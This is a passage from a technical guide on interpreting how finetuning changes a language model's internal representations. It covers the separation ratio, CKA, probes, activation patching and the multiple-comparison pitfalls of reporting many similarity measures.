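The old probe is less accurate than the new one because of the mean shift. If 8 of the 20 units are along the line between the centroids, toward the favorable side, about 18% of the unfavorable reviews end up on the wrong side of the old boundary. Moving the boundary by 8 units would restore the accuracy to 99%.

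None of this proves that the wider gap caused the better answers. Patching the change along this line into the base model would test that directly.

### If the ratio rises and CKA stays near 1

The labels may depend on a direction with little variance, in which case even a large change along it would barely lower CKA. You can test this by removing the base model's few largest principal components from both models' representations and computing CKA again. A clear drop would mean that those components had kept CKA high despite the change.

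Finetuning may instead have suppressed many faint directions unrelated to the labels. Suppose the spread comes from one direction with variance 100 and 4,000 directions with variance 0.1 each. Removing the faint directions reduces the spread from 22.4 to 10 and more than doubles the ratio, but CKA is still about 0.998 if the gap between clusters is small. In this case, the distance between centroids stays the same, the ratio may also rise for unrelated labels, and a well-trained probe gains little.

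A third possibility is that the clusters were already so far apart that they dominate CKA. Subtracting the cluster centroid from each input's representation and computing CKA on what remains would show whether finetuning rearranged the inputs within the clusters.

### If the ratio stays the same and CKA is low

There are several candidate explanations, each with its own test:

- Finetuning rearranged the inputs by a property that the labels don't cover. Compute the ratio for other labels, or let an algorithm find clusters in both models and read the inputs in each one.
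- The clusters swapped places. List the distance between every pair of centroids before and after.
- A few extreme inputs dominate the score. Leave out the 1% of inputs farthest from the center in either model and see whether CKA recovers.
- One direction grew much larger. Remove the finetuned model's largest principal component from both models and compute CKA again.
- Any further training would have had this effect. Compare the score with that of the shuffled-label run, and check whether the CKA between two seeds is close to the product of their scores with the base model.

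### If both change

One change can explain both results, as in the invented example. If CKA is much lower than the change in the gap alone would make it, something else has changed too.

Computing CKA after subtracting each input's cluster centroid shows whether finetuning changed the arrangement of inputs within clusters. A score near 1 means that each cluster moved as a whole and its members kept their relative positions. A low score means that finetuning also rearranged the members. A new probe for an unrelated label, such as input length, can then test whether this rearrangement made other information harder to read. If the probe's accuracy doesn't drop, the information has probably only moved to other directions.

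If the ratio fell, it may be because the spread grew. If a new probe still works well, that suggests the extra spread is in directions that don't matter for telling the labels apart.

### If neither changes but behavior does

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for all of the difference. The change may be in a later layer or at a different token position than the ones measured. The researcher can check this by repeating the measurements there. The change may also be a mean shift or a rotation of the whole layer, which the base model's probe can help detect.

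Patching can locate the change more directly. The researcher runs the finetuned model but replaces its activations at every token in the chosen layer with the base model's. If the new behavior remains, the weights after that layer are enough to produce it. If it disappears, it depends on a change in the activations that the ratio and CKA missed.

The behavior may also have changed on only a few inputs. If 40 of 2,000 answers differ, averages over all 2,000 inputs may barely change. Repeating the measurements on those 40 inputs could reveal the change, though the estimates will be noisy with so few inputs. The researcher should then confirm the result on new inputs of the same kind.

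### One measure or many

Researchers disagree about how many measures a study should use. In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on one measure is fragile and makes cherry-picking easy. When they compared 35 image models, CKA and other measures of geometry separated families of models more clearly than a measure that allowed any linear map between representations. A researcher could therefore have stressed or played down the differences between families by choosing which measure to report. Xiong and colleagues also recommend using several measures together.

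Using more measures also makes it more likely that a researcher will find a favorable result by chance. Six measures, each taken at 32 layers and three token positions, give 576 results. If finetuning had no effect and each result had a 5% chance of looking significant, we would expect about 29 to look significant. Many of the results would be correlated, but picking out the best one would still be misleading.

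In simulations with random data, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA score over all pairs of layers rose with the number of layers, even though the models had nothing in common. Correcting each score separately didn't fully solve the problem. Instead, for each shuffle, they shuffle the inputs in the same way at all layers and record the highest score over all pairs. They then compare the real highest score with the highest scores from the shuffles.

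Wu and colleagues merged several measures into one score, which distinguished between model families better than any single measure. But their method relies on comparisons among many models, so it doesn't suit a study of one base model and one finetuned version. A merged score would also hide whether clusters moved apart or tightened.

It is better to name one main measure in advance, along with the layer, token position, labels and expected direction of change. The separation ratio suits questions about particular groups, and debiased CKA suits questions about the overall arrangement of the representations. The researcher should still report every other measure computed, including those that don't support the main result. If one of them gives an unexpected result, the researcher can treat it as a hypothesis to test on new inputs and a new finetuning run.
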